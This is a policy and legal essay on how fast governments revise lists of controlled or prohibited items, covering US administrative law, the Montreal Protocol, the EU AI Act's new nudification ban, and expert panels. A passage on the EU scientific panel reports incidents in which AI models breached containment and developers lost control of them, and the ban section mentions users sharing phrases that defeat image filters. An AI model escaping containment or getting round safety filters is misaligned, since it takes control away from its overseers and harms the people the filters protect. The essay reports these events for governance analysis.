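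Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices more leniently. If Congress banned "manipulative" AI and an agency applied the word to a new kind of chatbot, a court would decide whether the word covered it. If Congress instead told the agency to set a training-compute threshold and gave it criteria, the court would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its powers and given good reasons. *Loper Bright* therefore makes it riskier to rely on broad wording, but Congress can still give an agency clear power to revise a list.

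The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency a principle to guide its decisions. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telecommunications fee by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress had "sufficiently guided and constrained" the agency's discretion (quoted in E&E News, *Supreme Court declines to further sap agencies’ authority*). The Court also accepted the agency's reliance on a private company to help run the programme, which suggests that an agency could take advice from an outside technical body if it kept the final decision.

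The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that nothing in the Supreme Court's earlier decisions would prevent it from striking down another law for delegating too much power. Some justices who favour stricter limits on delegation accept broader delegation in foreign affairs. A power to add any "dangerous" AI practice to a domestic list would therefore be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than BIS's power over exports.

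An agency using an older law for AI could also face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not let the President impose tariffs, but the justices disagreed about the doctrine, as Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes. The legal scholar Ronald Levin considers the doctrine "more tenuous" after that case, in a series introduced in The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026). But the government still lost, so an express power to amend the list would be much safer than a new reading of an old law.

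### Can a treaty body change American law?

The leading case arose from the Montreal Protocol's critical-use exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for these uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the other 1,283 from existing stocks. In an earlier decision, the parties had told countries to authorise new production only if their stocks were insufficient.

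The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised all 7,659 tonnes without first deducting what American companies already held. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The record suggested that companies' stocks were at least as large as the country's whole allowance for the year.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), holding that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", the statute that implements the protocol. The judges regarded the exemption clause as an agreement to reach a later agreement, which the parties could enforce through diplomacy but not in an American court. They wrote that if the members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think this had changed American law.

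The judges also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's approval. The judges read the statute more narrowly to avoid deciding whether the Constitution permitted this.

Cotter (2008) argues in *Limiting Congressional Treaty Power* that EPA exceeded its authority by allowing more methyl bromide than the protocol permitted. NRDC also challenged the 2007 exemption, but the same court rejected that case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

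The 2006 ruling does not cover the protocol's adjustments, which are binding changes to existing limits, though commentators sometimes extend it to them. NRDC and EPA agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had defined the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". One of the judges, Harry Edwards, called the holding "precise and limited".

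The constitutional argument could also apply to adjustments, because they too change a country's obligations without a new Senate vote. But the court used that argument to choose between two readings of a statute. Where Congress has clearly given adjustments domestic effect, a court would find it harder to avoid the constitutional question, and it might uphold the law.

### Giving a treaty list effect in advance

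The Clean Air Act contains three models for a law on AI prohibitions. Its definition of the Montreal Protocol automatically includes new adjustments. Section 606 instead requires EPA to issue stricter rules, after public comment, if the parties to the protocol speed up a schedule. The methyl bromide provision, which Congress added in 1998, required EPA to follow the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter, so it gives no effect to later changes.

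The automatic model is the fastest, but it raises the most serious objections. Foreign governments could outvote the United States and create duties for American companies that no American official had approved. If the treaty body consisted of independent experts, neither voters nor the President could remove them. Companies might also miss a change unless a US agency published it. These objections are somewhat weaker if the body can only adjust numbers on an existing list, or if the United States can refuse a change within a fixed period.

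Requiring an agency to adopt each change is legally safer, because an American official makes the final decision and a court can review it. Ordinary public comment could add a year or more. Congress could remove most of that delay by exempting these rules from the APA, as it did for export controls, and setting a deadline. Without a deadline, even a change the government supports can take a long time to reach US regulations, as the Novichok listing did.

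Congress might also want the power to block a change. It cannot give that power to one house or a committee, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law to overturn such decisions. A President who supported the treaty body could therefore veto a bill to block its changes. Congress would have more control if each change needed its approval, but then no change could take effect until Congress acted.

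## The EU AI Act: what the Commission can amend and what it cannot

The AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, amend several lists and a threshold, but only the European Parliament and the Council can amend the list of prohibited practices. They have changed that list once since 2024, to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That amendment is the only direct evidence so far on whether a legislature is too slow to revise a list of AI prohibitions.

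Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, social scoring, and inferring people's emotions at work or in schools.

### How a delegated act works

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts rests on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Any law that grants this power must define the power's aims, content, scope and duration. Only the legislature can decide the essential elements, broadly those that involve the main political choices. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules for patrols at sea borders partly because they gave border guards powers that could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. The case concerned an older kind of delegation, but it suggests that such interference can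 make a rule an essential element.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, a month longer than the normal period for the EU dual-use list, and can extend this by another three. A delegated act can take effect sooner if both confirm that they will not object. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council. Neither can edit the text, so they have to accept or reject all of it.

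Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. Most of the powers in the AI Act run for five years from 1 August 2024. They then renew automatically unless either institution opposes this at least three months before the period ends.

### What the Commission can change

| Part of the AI Act | What it does | Who can change it |
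|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Lists uses that face strict requirements, such as screening job applicants | Commission, within the eight existing areas |
| Area headings in Annex III | Set those eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement | Parliament and Council |
| Compute threshold in Article 51 | Presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk | Commission |
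| Criteria in Annex XIII | Guide the Commission when it designates an individual model as a systemic risk | Commission |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | Require companies to label deepfakes, for example | Parliament and Council |
| Prohibited practices in Article 5 | Make certain AI systems and uses illegal | Parliament and Council |

The Commission can also amend several technical annexes, such as the list of documents that a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must prepare.

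Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

The compute threshold is easier to change because it is only a number. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach it in

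$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.5 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 29 days. A company whose model passes the threshold has to assess and reduce its risks but can still sell it. In general, then, the Commission can help decide which AI systems face extra duties, but not which ones are illegal.

The Commission had apparently not amended Annex III by May 2026, since its first yearly review assessed the list that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. It is less clear whether it has used its other powers. There is therefore no record of how long the AI Act's fast procedure takes in practice, except that a delegated act will normally wait three months after the Commission adopts it before taking effect.

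### The first yearly review

Article 112(1), which the European Commission reproduces on its web page *Article 112*, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Article 5 and Annex III need amending. This duty ends with the period of delegated power under Article 97, even though the Commission has no delegated power to amend Article 5. If Parliament or the Council lets the original powers lapse in 2029, the yearly assessment of the prohibitions in Article 5 could end too.

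The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the AI Act entered into force. Most of its evidence was about a year old. The Commission had consulted member states in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July, and its analysis of AI incidents covered incidents only up to the end of May 2025.

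The AI Act has no explicit criteria for adding a prohibition, so the Commission inferred two conditions from the law's purpose. First, a new or emerging practice that Article 5 does not cover must undermine EU values or fundamental rights. Second, other EU legislation must leave a regulatory gap. If both conditions are met, the Commission will consider proposing a law.

Most of the member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change Article 5, and nine sent written statements agreeing. They pointed out that the prohibitions had applied only since February and that authorities could not yet enforce them. This was a reasonable response to whether the existing prohibitions worked, but it was less relevant to whether the list had left something out, because a government can notice an unlisted practice without having enforced the listed ones.

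One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission marked the idea for monitoring but thought other EU laws already covered the risks well enough, citing among others a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. That directive makes it a crime to supply software designed mainly for such attacks. It does little about a general-purpose AI system that will write malware for anyone who asks, unless the supplier intends this. Whether this leaves a gap depends on whether the aim is to punish attackers and their suppliers or to make AI companies prevent misuse.

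The Commission received 547 responses to its public consultation. Just over 10 per cent proposed new prohibitions, and the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. Some respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to migration control. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it lacked evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people there. Nobody could have supplied that evidence, since those rules did not yet apply.

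The incident analysis was more useful. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD had collected, mostly from news reports. It studied about 30 per cent of them more closely and considered some 750 potentially relevant to Article 5. Many involved sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, which the Commission concluded Article 5 did not cover. The article's bans on manipulation and exploitation apply when an AI system leads somebody into harmful behaviour, and it usually has not led the person shown in a deepfake to do anything.

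In its conclusions, the European Commission called this a "potential regulatory gap" that it would analyse further. It considered the evidence on other practices too limited and wrote that a fuller evaluation would be possible once the prohibitions had applied for at least a year. This passage may have been out of date when the Commission published it, because the prohibitions had by then applied for more than fifteen months. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had agreed to close the gap thirteen days before publication.

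The review also shows the limits of the Commission's power over high-risk uses. The use of AI for political disinformation falls within an existing area of Annex III, so the Commission could add it by delegated act if the risk were great enough. It preferred to examine first whether its forthcoming guidelines could bring some of these systems under a listed use. Most self-help chatbots that offer emotional support do not fit any listed use, and it is hard to see which of the eight areas they belong to, so listing them could require legislation.

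### How the ban on nudification passed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules on high-risk systems. It contained no new prohibition. Around the turn of the year, people began using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress real people in photographs. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Grok helped create millions of sexually explicit images without consent, some of them of children. A Greek news report, Newsit's *Η Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση απαγόρευσε τις εφαρμογές ΑΙ που «γδύνουν» ανθρώπους*, describes the scandal as decisive in speeding up EU action.

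Spain proposed adding a ban to the omnibus. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records other governments' reactions as of late February. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, but Belgium did not want the ban to delay the rest of the bill, Ireland asked for careful drafting, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland objected to adding prohibitions because they could delay the bill, and companies needed to know well before August whether the high-risk rules would apply to them.

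| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the omnibus without a ban |
| Turn of the year | Grok controversy |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council negotiators agree on a text that includes the ban |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves it |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban starts to apply |

Negotiators reached agreement about four months after the controversy began, and the ban started to apply seven months after that. Four of those seven months were a transition period that the legislators chose to give companies, so a faster procedure might not have removed them.

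Closing the gap took longer. Entrevue dates the spread of this technology to 2017, so it existed well before the AI Act was drafted. The original prohibitions, which did not cover it, began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the gap lasted exactly 22 months from that date. BIS took about 17 months to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 and 37 months to regulate rented chips. On this rough comparison, a parliament was evidently not much slower than an agency in this case.

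It was also an unusually favourable case for legislation. As a rule, only the Commission can propose EU laws, but Parliament and the Council can amend a bill once it is before them. The omnibus gave them that opportunity within weeks of the controversy. They also had a deadline, because the high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August 2026 if the bill had not passed. The regulation entered into force six days earlier. The AI Act had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A short bill containing one ban would probably have been much quicker, but legislators would first have had to persuade the Commission to propose it.

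Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said the Commission had not done enough about the problem. He thought it lacked the necessary tools and perhaps the determination.

### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Under the ban, a provider may not supply an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or to generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for one of these purposes, so a user who produces such material by accident does not commit an offence under the AI Act.

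For general-purpose systems, such as an ordinary image generator, the test has two parts. The provider breaks the ban if

- the prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that a user can obtain without significant technical modification, and
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

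According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output.

A company that offers an image generator with up-to-date filters complies even if a few users get round them, but it has to respond if people start sharing a phrase that reliably defeats them. An app that advertises its ability to undress people is illegal whatever filters it has, unless it obtains the consent of the people shown. If somebody substantially modifies an openly published model for this purpose and distributes the result, that person is mainly responsible, not the original developer.

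Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had welcomed the plan in *Addition to the AI Act* but asked legislators to protect legitimate uses. The final text does this by excluding cartoonish depictions and edits that do not make an existing image more explicit, such as changing the background. It also allows certain medical uses, as well as testing whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material, if national law permits this.

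The legislators put a broad standard inside a list by tying safeguards to the state of the art. Providers have to improve their filters as better ones become available, without any amendment to Article 5. The drawback is that the regulation does not state an acceptable failure rate. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of a million attempts still lets through a thousand images, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a regulator would consider that sufficient.

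The Commission's guidelines should help, but they were not ready when the ban began. According to The Brussels Times (2026), the Commission published a draft and invited comments until 8 January 2027. That deadline was more than five weeks after companies became liable for fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Doubts about enforcement

On 3 December, the day after the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short a time to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had known the start date for more than four months.

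The omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and of those built into very large online platforms. The AI Office therefore supervises Grok on X. National authorities supervise most small nudification apps, but in May 2026 member states were still deciding which authorities would do this.

Unlike a large company with European customers and offices, a small website run from outside the EU may have no good reason to pay attention to a fine, and it can reappear under a new name. The Commission has therefore also approached the companies that help people find these services. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their app stores, search engine and social networks. AlgorithmWatch's *How to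 actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for the Commission to enforce platforms' obligations faster and more consistently, with substantial fines.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to force large companies to think more about safeguards. Even these modest effects would be a real improvement if most of the images came from a few popular services. Reducing abuse through small foreign websites will depend more on app stores, search engines and investigators than on any further change to Article 5.

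### Should the Commission be able to amend Article 5?

A general power to add prohibitions would probably be unlawful under Article 290. In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council acknowledged that the new bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explained why they considered the restrictions justified. Deciding when such a restriction is justified looks like an essential element of the law. A narrower power would be easier to defend, such as a power to specify which safeguards are adequate or to extend a ban to systems that do nearly the same thing as one already banned.

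A delegated power to amend Article 5 would have saved little time in 2026. Suppose the Commission had started work on 1 January and taken three months to consult experts and write the text. If Parliament and the Council had then used their normal three months, the ban could have entered into force around 1 July instead of 27 July. Had no suitable bill been under negotiation, the difference could easily have been a year or more, which is the strongest practical reason for delegating the power.

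But the Commission might not have used the power. In May 2026, months after the Grok controversy began, it was still calling for further analysis of the gap. The legislative procedure did not cause the delay in its yearly review either. Supporters of delegation could reply that the Commission was cautious because the decision belonged to others, and that it would have faced more pressure to act if it had the power. That is possible, though Lagodinsky's criticism suggests that some legislators would not want to rely on the Commission.

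Delegation would also make contested measures easier to adopt. A new law needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, whereas a delegated act takes effect unless one of them gathers enough votes to stop it. This difference matters little for nudification, which hardly anyone defends, but it would matter much more for emotion recognition at borders, which some people see as a useful security tool and others as an abuse of vulnerable migrants. Legislators can also negotiate exceptions to a new law, as they did for medical images and safety testing, but they cannot add any to a delegated act.

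A power to delete prohibitions as well as add them would let the Commission weaken the list as quickly as BIS suspended its ownership rule for subsidiaries. The Commission can already remove uses from the high-risk list, and the omnibus relaxed or postponed several other parts of the AI Act. People who support delegation because they want stronger prohibitions should therefore ask for a power that only allows additions.

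A temporary power might keep most of the benefit. The Commission could ban a practice for, say, a year while Parliament and the Council considered a permanent law, and the ban would lapse if they did not pass one. This resembles the emergency power over new drugs in the United States. Such a power would have helped if the Grok controversy had arisen when no AI bill was under negotiation, and legislators would still have made the lasting decision. It would need strict criteria, because even a one-year ban can put a small company out of business, and the Court of Justice might still hold that only the legislature can impose such a ban.

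## Expert panels and the detection of gaps

Even an emergency power is useless until somebody notices a gap. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who could help with this, but the Commission published its first yearly review of the prohibitions on 20 May 2026, twelve days before it appointed the panel. Older regimes have had expert panels for decades, and the panels' records help show whether list changes are late because nobody saw the problem or because governments did not act on it.

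### Five kinds of panel

| Panel | Who appoints members | Can it start an inquiry? | What information can it demand? | Must anyone act on its findings? | How often does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels | The parties, for senior posts | Partly; the parties set the main questions | None | No | Every four years; the technology panel also reports yearly |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | The Director-General, from governments' nominees | Yes, but the Director-General asks most of the questions | None | No | After its sessions, and before each five-yearly review of the treaty |
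| BIS technical advisory committees | The Commerce Department | They can raise subjects | None | Rarely | They meet several times a year, partly in private |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | The European Commission | Yes | It can ask the Commission to demand information from AI companies | No | No fixed schedule |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | Largely, within a broad mandate | None | No | Yearly |

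The Montreal Protocol has three panels, which cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel has committees for particular industries, such as solvents and refrigeration. The panels cannot require the parties to control a substance, but under the fast procedure the parties must base adjustments on the panels' assessments.

Most members of the BIS committees come from industry, and they need security clearances to see confidential material. Under the export regulations, if a committee certifies that foreign suppliers already sell a comparable product, BIS has to assess the claim. But this helps only companies that want a control relaxed. A committee that discovers a gap has no equivalent way to make BIS tighten a control.

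### The EU panel's alerts

The EU panel has 60 members who serve renewable two-year terms. It can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or if the model appears to meet the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk.

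The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets panel members start work on an alert without waiting for a request. The alert then needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to seek information from a company. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it.

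After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and ask the company to take measures. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk. The binding text, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it could lawfully do nothing. The European Commission's *Recital 163* suggests a more automatic response, describing alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations".

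These powers suit some gaps in the list of prohibited practices much better than others. An alert has to concern a general-purpose model, so the panel could have issued one about the model behind Grok, but not about a small nudification app that runs on a narrow image model, however many people the app harms. The panel can still raise the subject informally. The rules for the yearly review, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, require the Commission to consider the findings of "other relevant bodies or sources" but do not name the panel.

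### What the AI panels had done by late 2026

The EU panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

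At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on subjects including cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no qualified alert. Because the incidents the panel had helped investigate were already public, its ability to discover problems had not yet been tested.

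The General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel's 40 members in February 2026, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study* reports. The members serve three-year terms. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, and a fuller one is due in 2027. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory, so it is unlikely to propose entries for a particular country's control list.

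The panel did identify the difficulty that any such body faces, which is that by the time the evidence about an AI risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it (press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It also wrote that evaluation methods were underdeveloped and that the institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic" (quoted in The Indian Express's *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*).

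The preliminary report covered the increasing circulation of sexual deepfakes, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, but EU negotiators had agreed to ban nudification systems almost two months earlier. The panel was appointed in February and could hardly have reported much sooner. Even so, a yearly report is better for giving governments a common account of a problem than for alerting them to it.

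### Methyl bromide and n-propyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol's record on methyl bromide shows how quickly governments can respond to a panel. In October 1991, the scientific panel reported that each 10 per cent cut in atmospheric methyl bromide could help the ozone layer about as much as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years, provided that human activity accounted for a significant share of the emissions. Scientists did not yet know how much came from the oceans.

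The panel's job was to advise on the science, so it did not formally recommend a listing. The parties asked for more work on methyl bromide, and the panels supplied a special assessment in June 1992. In November the parties added the pesticide to the protocol, 13 months after the first warning and while the size of the natural sources was still uncertain. The amendment took effect in June 1994, so ratification took longer than the decision.

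American law may have helped. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out any substance it found to have an ozone-depleting potential of at least 0.2, and the estimates for methyl bromide were well above that. American producers and farmers therefore faced a ban whatever other countries did, which gave the US government a reason to want other countries bound too. In this case a scientific finding did oblige an agency to act, but under a national statute rather than the panel's own mandate.

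The solvents committee's 1997 warning about n-propyl bromide had far less effect. In 2001 the parties asked governments to encourage industry to limit its use and asked the technology panel to report on it every year. They have never listed it. Even the highest early estimate of its ozone-depleting potential was below the American trigger. The parties knew about this gap from the start, so better detection would have added little.

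### The Novichok agents

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals. It could have drawn attention to the Novichoks before anyone used one in Salisbury. In 2013, however, it said it had too little information to comment on the agents in Mirzayanov's 2008 memoir, so it did not recommend adding them to the schedules.

Governments probably had the missing information. American diplomatic cables from 2009, later published by WikiLeaks, show that the State Department instructed its delegates not to start conversations about the memoir and to avoid discussing its substance. The Board could read the published book but could not make a government confirm its contents. The Board's caution was scientifically respectable, but it meant that the official record contained no warning.

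The Board advised on new types of nerve agents in July 2018, at the Director-General's request and four months after the Salisbury attack. The parties adopted the new entries in November 2019. A panel with the power to demand information might have done better in 2013, but it is hard to imagine the parties giving 25 scientists access to their military secrets. More realistically, the Board could have reported that the published structures were plausible and that it could not verify them, which would at least have put the question to the parties.

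The Board was clearer about the police use of aerosolised sedatives. By 2018 it considered the technical discussion exhausted, but the parties did not adopt their decision against such use until December 2021, so scientific uncertainty explains little of the delay.

### Chips and outside observers

BIS consulted its technical advisory committees before it set the 2023 chip limits that covered Nvidia's A800. Their recommendations are not public. The committees do not appear to have given the first warning about the A800, which came from Reuters in November 2022. It is unclear whether they advised against leaving room for a chip like the H20, which SemiAnalysis described 23 days after BIS released the new limits. BIS may have understood the risk and decided to allow weaker chips anyway.

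Other gaps came to light outside the official panels. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips, and *The New York Times* reported on the links between Nettrix and Sugon. Egyptian protesters found the FinFisher documents. A panel that meets a few times a year will seldom find such gaps before reporters do, and perhaps it doesn't need to. It can still usefully check a report and explain which part of the list has failed.

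### Objections to expert panels

The most familiar objection to expert panels is that they include people from industry. A company's employee may play down a risk to protect a product, or recommend a threshold that the company can easily meet. Yet people in industry often know about substitutes and redesigns long before anyone else, and some have a reason to report them. A company that makes a rival solvent, for example, would be glad to see the parties control n-propyl bromide.

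The EU has tried to separate the two roles. Members of its scientific panel may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sit on a separate Advisory Forum, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. Keeping company staff off the panel makes it more credible but deprives it of inside knowledge, so it depends more on its access to company information. The independence rule could also cause problems for specialists who test models under contract to the companies that make them.

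Another worry is that panel members will be chosen for their nationality rather than their expertise. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) criticized member states for pressing the Commission to include national quotas. The rules aim for at least one expert from each EU country and reserve four fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and three associated countries. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a suitable specialist in advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to choose leading researchers and independent evaluators regardless of nationality.

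The published list suggests that the quotas affected the choice. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, including Malta and Cyprus, and 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationalities went to people from countries such as Canada, the United States and China. Without the quotas, the Commission might well have appointed more people of other nationalities. This doesn't show that any member is unqualified. National representation may make governments more willing to accept an unwelcome finding, which helps if they later have to vote on it.

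I expect the panel's dependence on the Commission to matter more. The Commission appoints the members and the chair, and can dismiss an expert who breaks the independence or confidentiality rules. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Alessandro Abate, whom the AI Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser, was also on the panel's published list in November. This isn't improper, because the independence rules concern AI companies, but critics of the Commission may want more distance between it and the panel.

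Pay also makes the experts more dependent on the AI Office, because they earn fees for tasks it requests, while the regulation provides none for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The best reply to these concerns is that 31 members can issue an alert whether or not the AI Office wants one, and that most of them work at universities or other institutions outside the Commission.

### Where the time was lost

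| Gap | First warning or public report used here | Decision to close it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide | October 1991 | November 1992 | 13 months |
| n-Propyl bromide | April 1997 | None | More than 29 years |
| HFCs | June 2005 | October 2016 | More than 11 years |
| Novichoks | 2008 | November 2019 | About 11 years |
| A800 chip | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| Rented chips | March 2023 | November 2026 | 44 months |

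In each of the five cases that ended in a decision to close a gap, somebody had described the gap publicly, or told the parties about it, at least eleven months before the decision. Some of that time went into useful work, such as testing new chip limits. Disagreement, secrecy or waiting for a crisis accounted for much of the rest. Nudification fits this pattern, since the technology was spreading before the AI Act existed and the Grok controversy changed how urgently legislators treated it.

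The comparison is biased because the intervals begin with a warning and leave out the time before it. The table also omits any gap that nobody has noticed. For the A800, the unreported period was short because Nvidia began production only a few months before Reuters reported the chip. The illegal production of CFC-11, which was a violation rather than a gap, went unreported for about six years.

AI could produce more cases of the second kind. A chip for sale has a published specification, but outsiders may see little when a developer uses a dangerous model internally or a customer rents computing power. Journalists and academics are less likely to find such conduct unaided. The EU panel's ability to request company records is therefore more useful here than another yearly survey of published research, if the AI Office grants the requests.

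## Revision cycles compared with the pace of AI

Even when regulators know about a gap, AI systems keep improving while the regulators work on a rule. How much this matters depends on how fast AI is changing, which researchers can measure only roughly, and on whether the prohibition depends on capability.

The table below lists the times to closure from the earlier cases. Its last two columns estimate how much AI would change in the same time, assuming that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four months and that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over $m$ months, task length therefore grows by a factor of $2^{m/4}$, and the compute needed falls by a factor of $3^{m/12}$.

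| Gap | Period counted | Time to closure | Growth in task length | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 chip | November 2022 to November 2023 | 12 months | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| H20 chip | November 2023 to April 2025 | 17 months | 19-fold | 5-fold |
| Nudification systems | February 2025 to December 2026 | 22 months | 45-fold | 7-fold |
| Novichok agents | March 2018 to June 2020 | 27 months | 108-fold | 12-fold |
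| Chips rented abroad | October 2023 to November 2026 | 37 months | 600-fold | 30-fold |
| Intrusion software, EU | March 2011 to end of 2014 | 45 months | 2,400-fold | 60-fold |
| Intrusion software, US | March 2011 to March 2022 | 11 years | Too long to extrapolate | Too long to extrapolate |
| HFCs | Early 1990s to January 2019 | More than 25 years | Too long to extrapolate | Too long to extrapolate |
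| n-Propyl bromide | Since April 1997 | Still open | – | – |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Rule suspended since November 2025 | Open again | – | – |

The start dates are not strictly comparable, because nudification systems and the structures of the Novichok agents were public years before the dates used here.

Formal procedure accounts for only part of these delays. A Montreal adjustment usually binds the parties about nine months after adoption, and task length would grow almost fivefold in that time. It would grow by a factor of 2.8 during the compulsory six-month wait alone, and by a factor of about 7 in the eleven months between the Grok controversy and the start of the EU's ban.

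### How fast task length is growing

The four-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

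$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, and an agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

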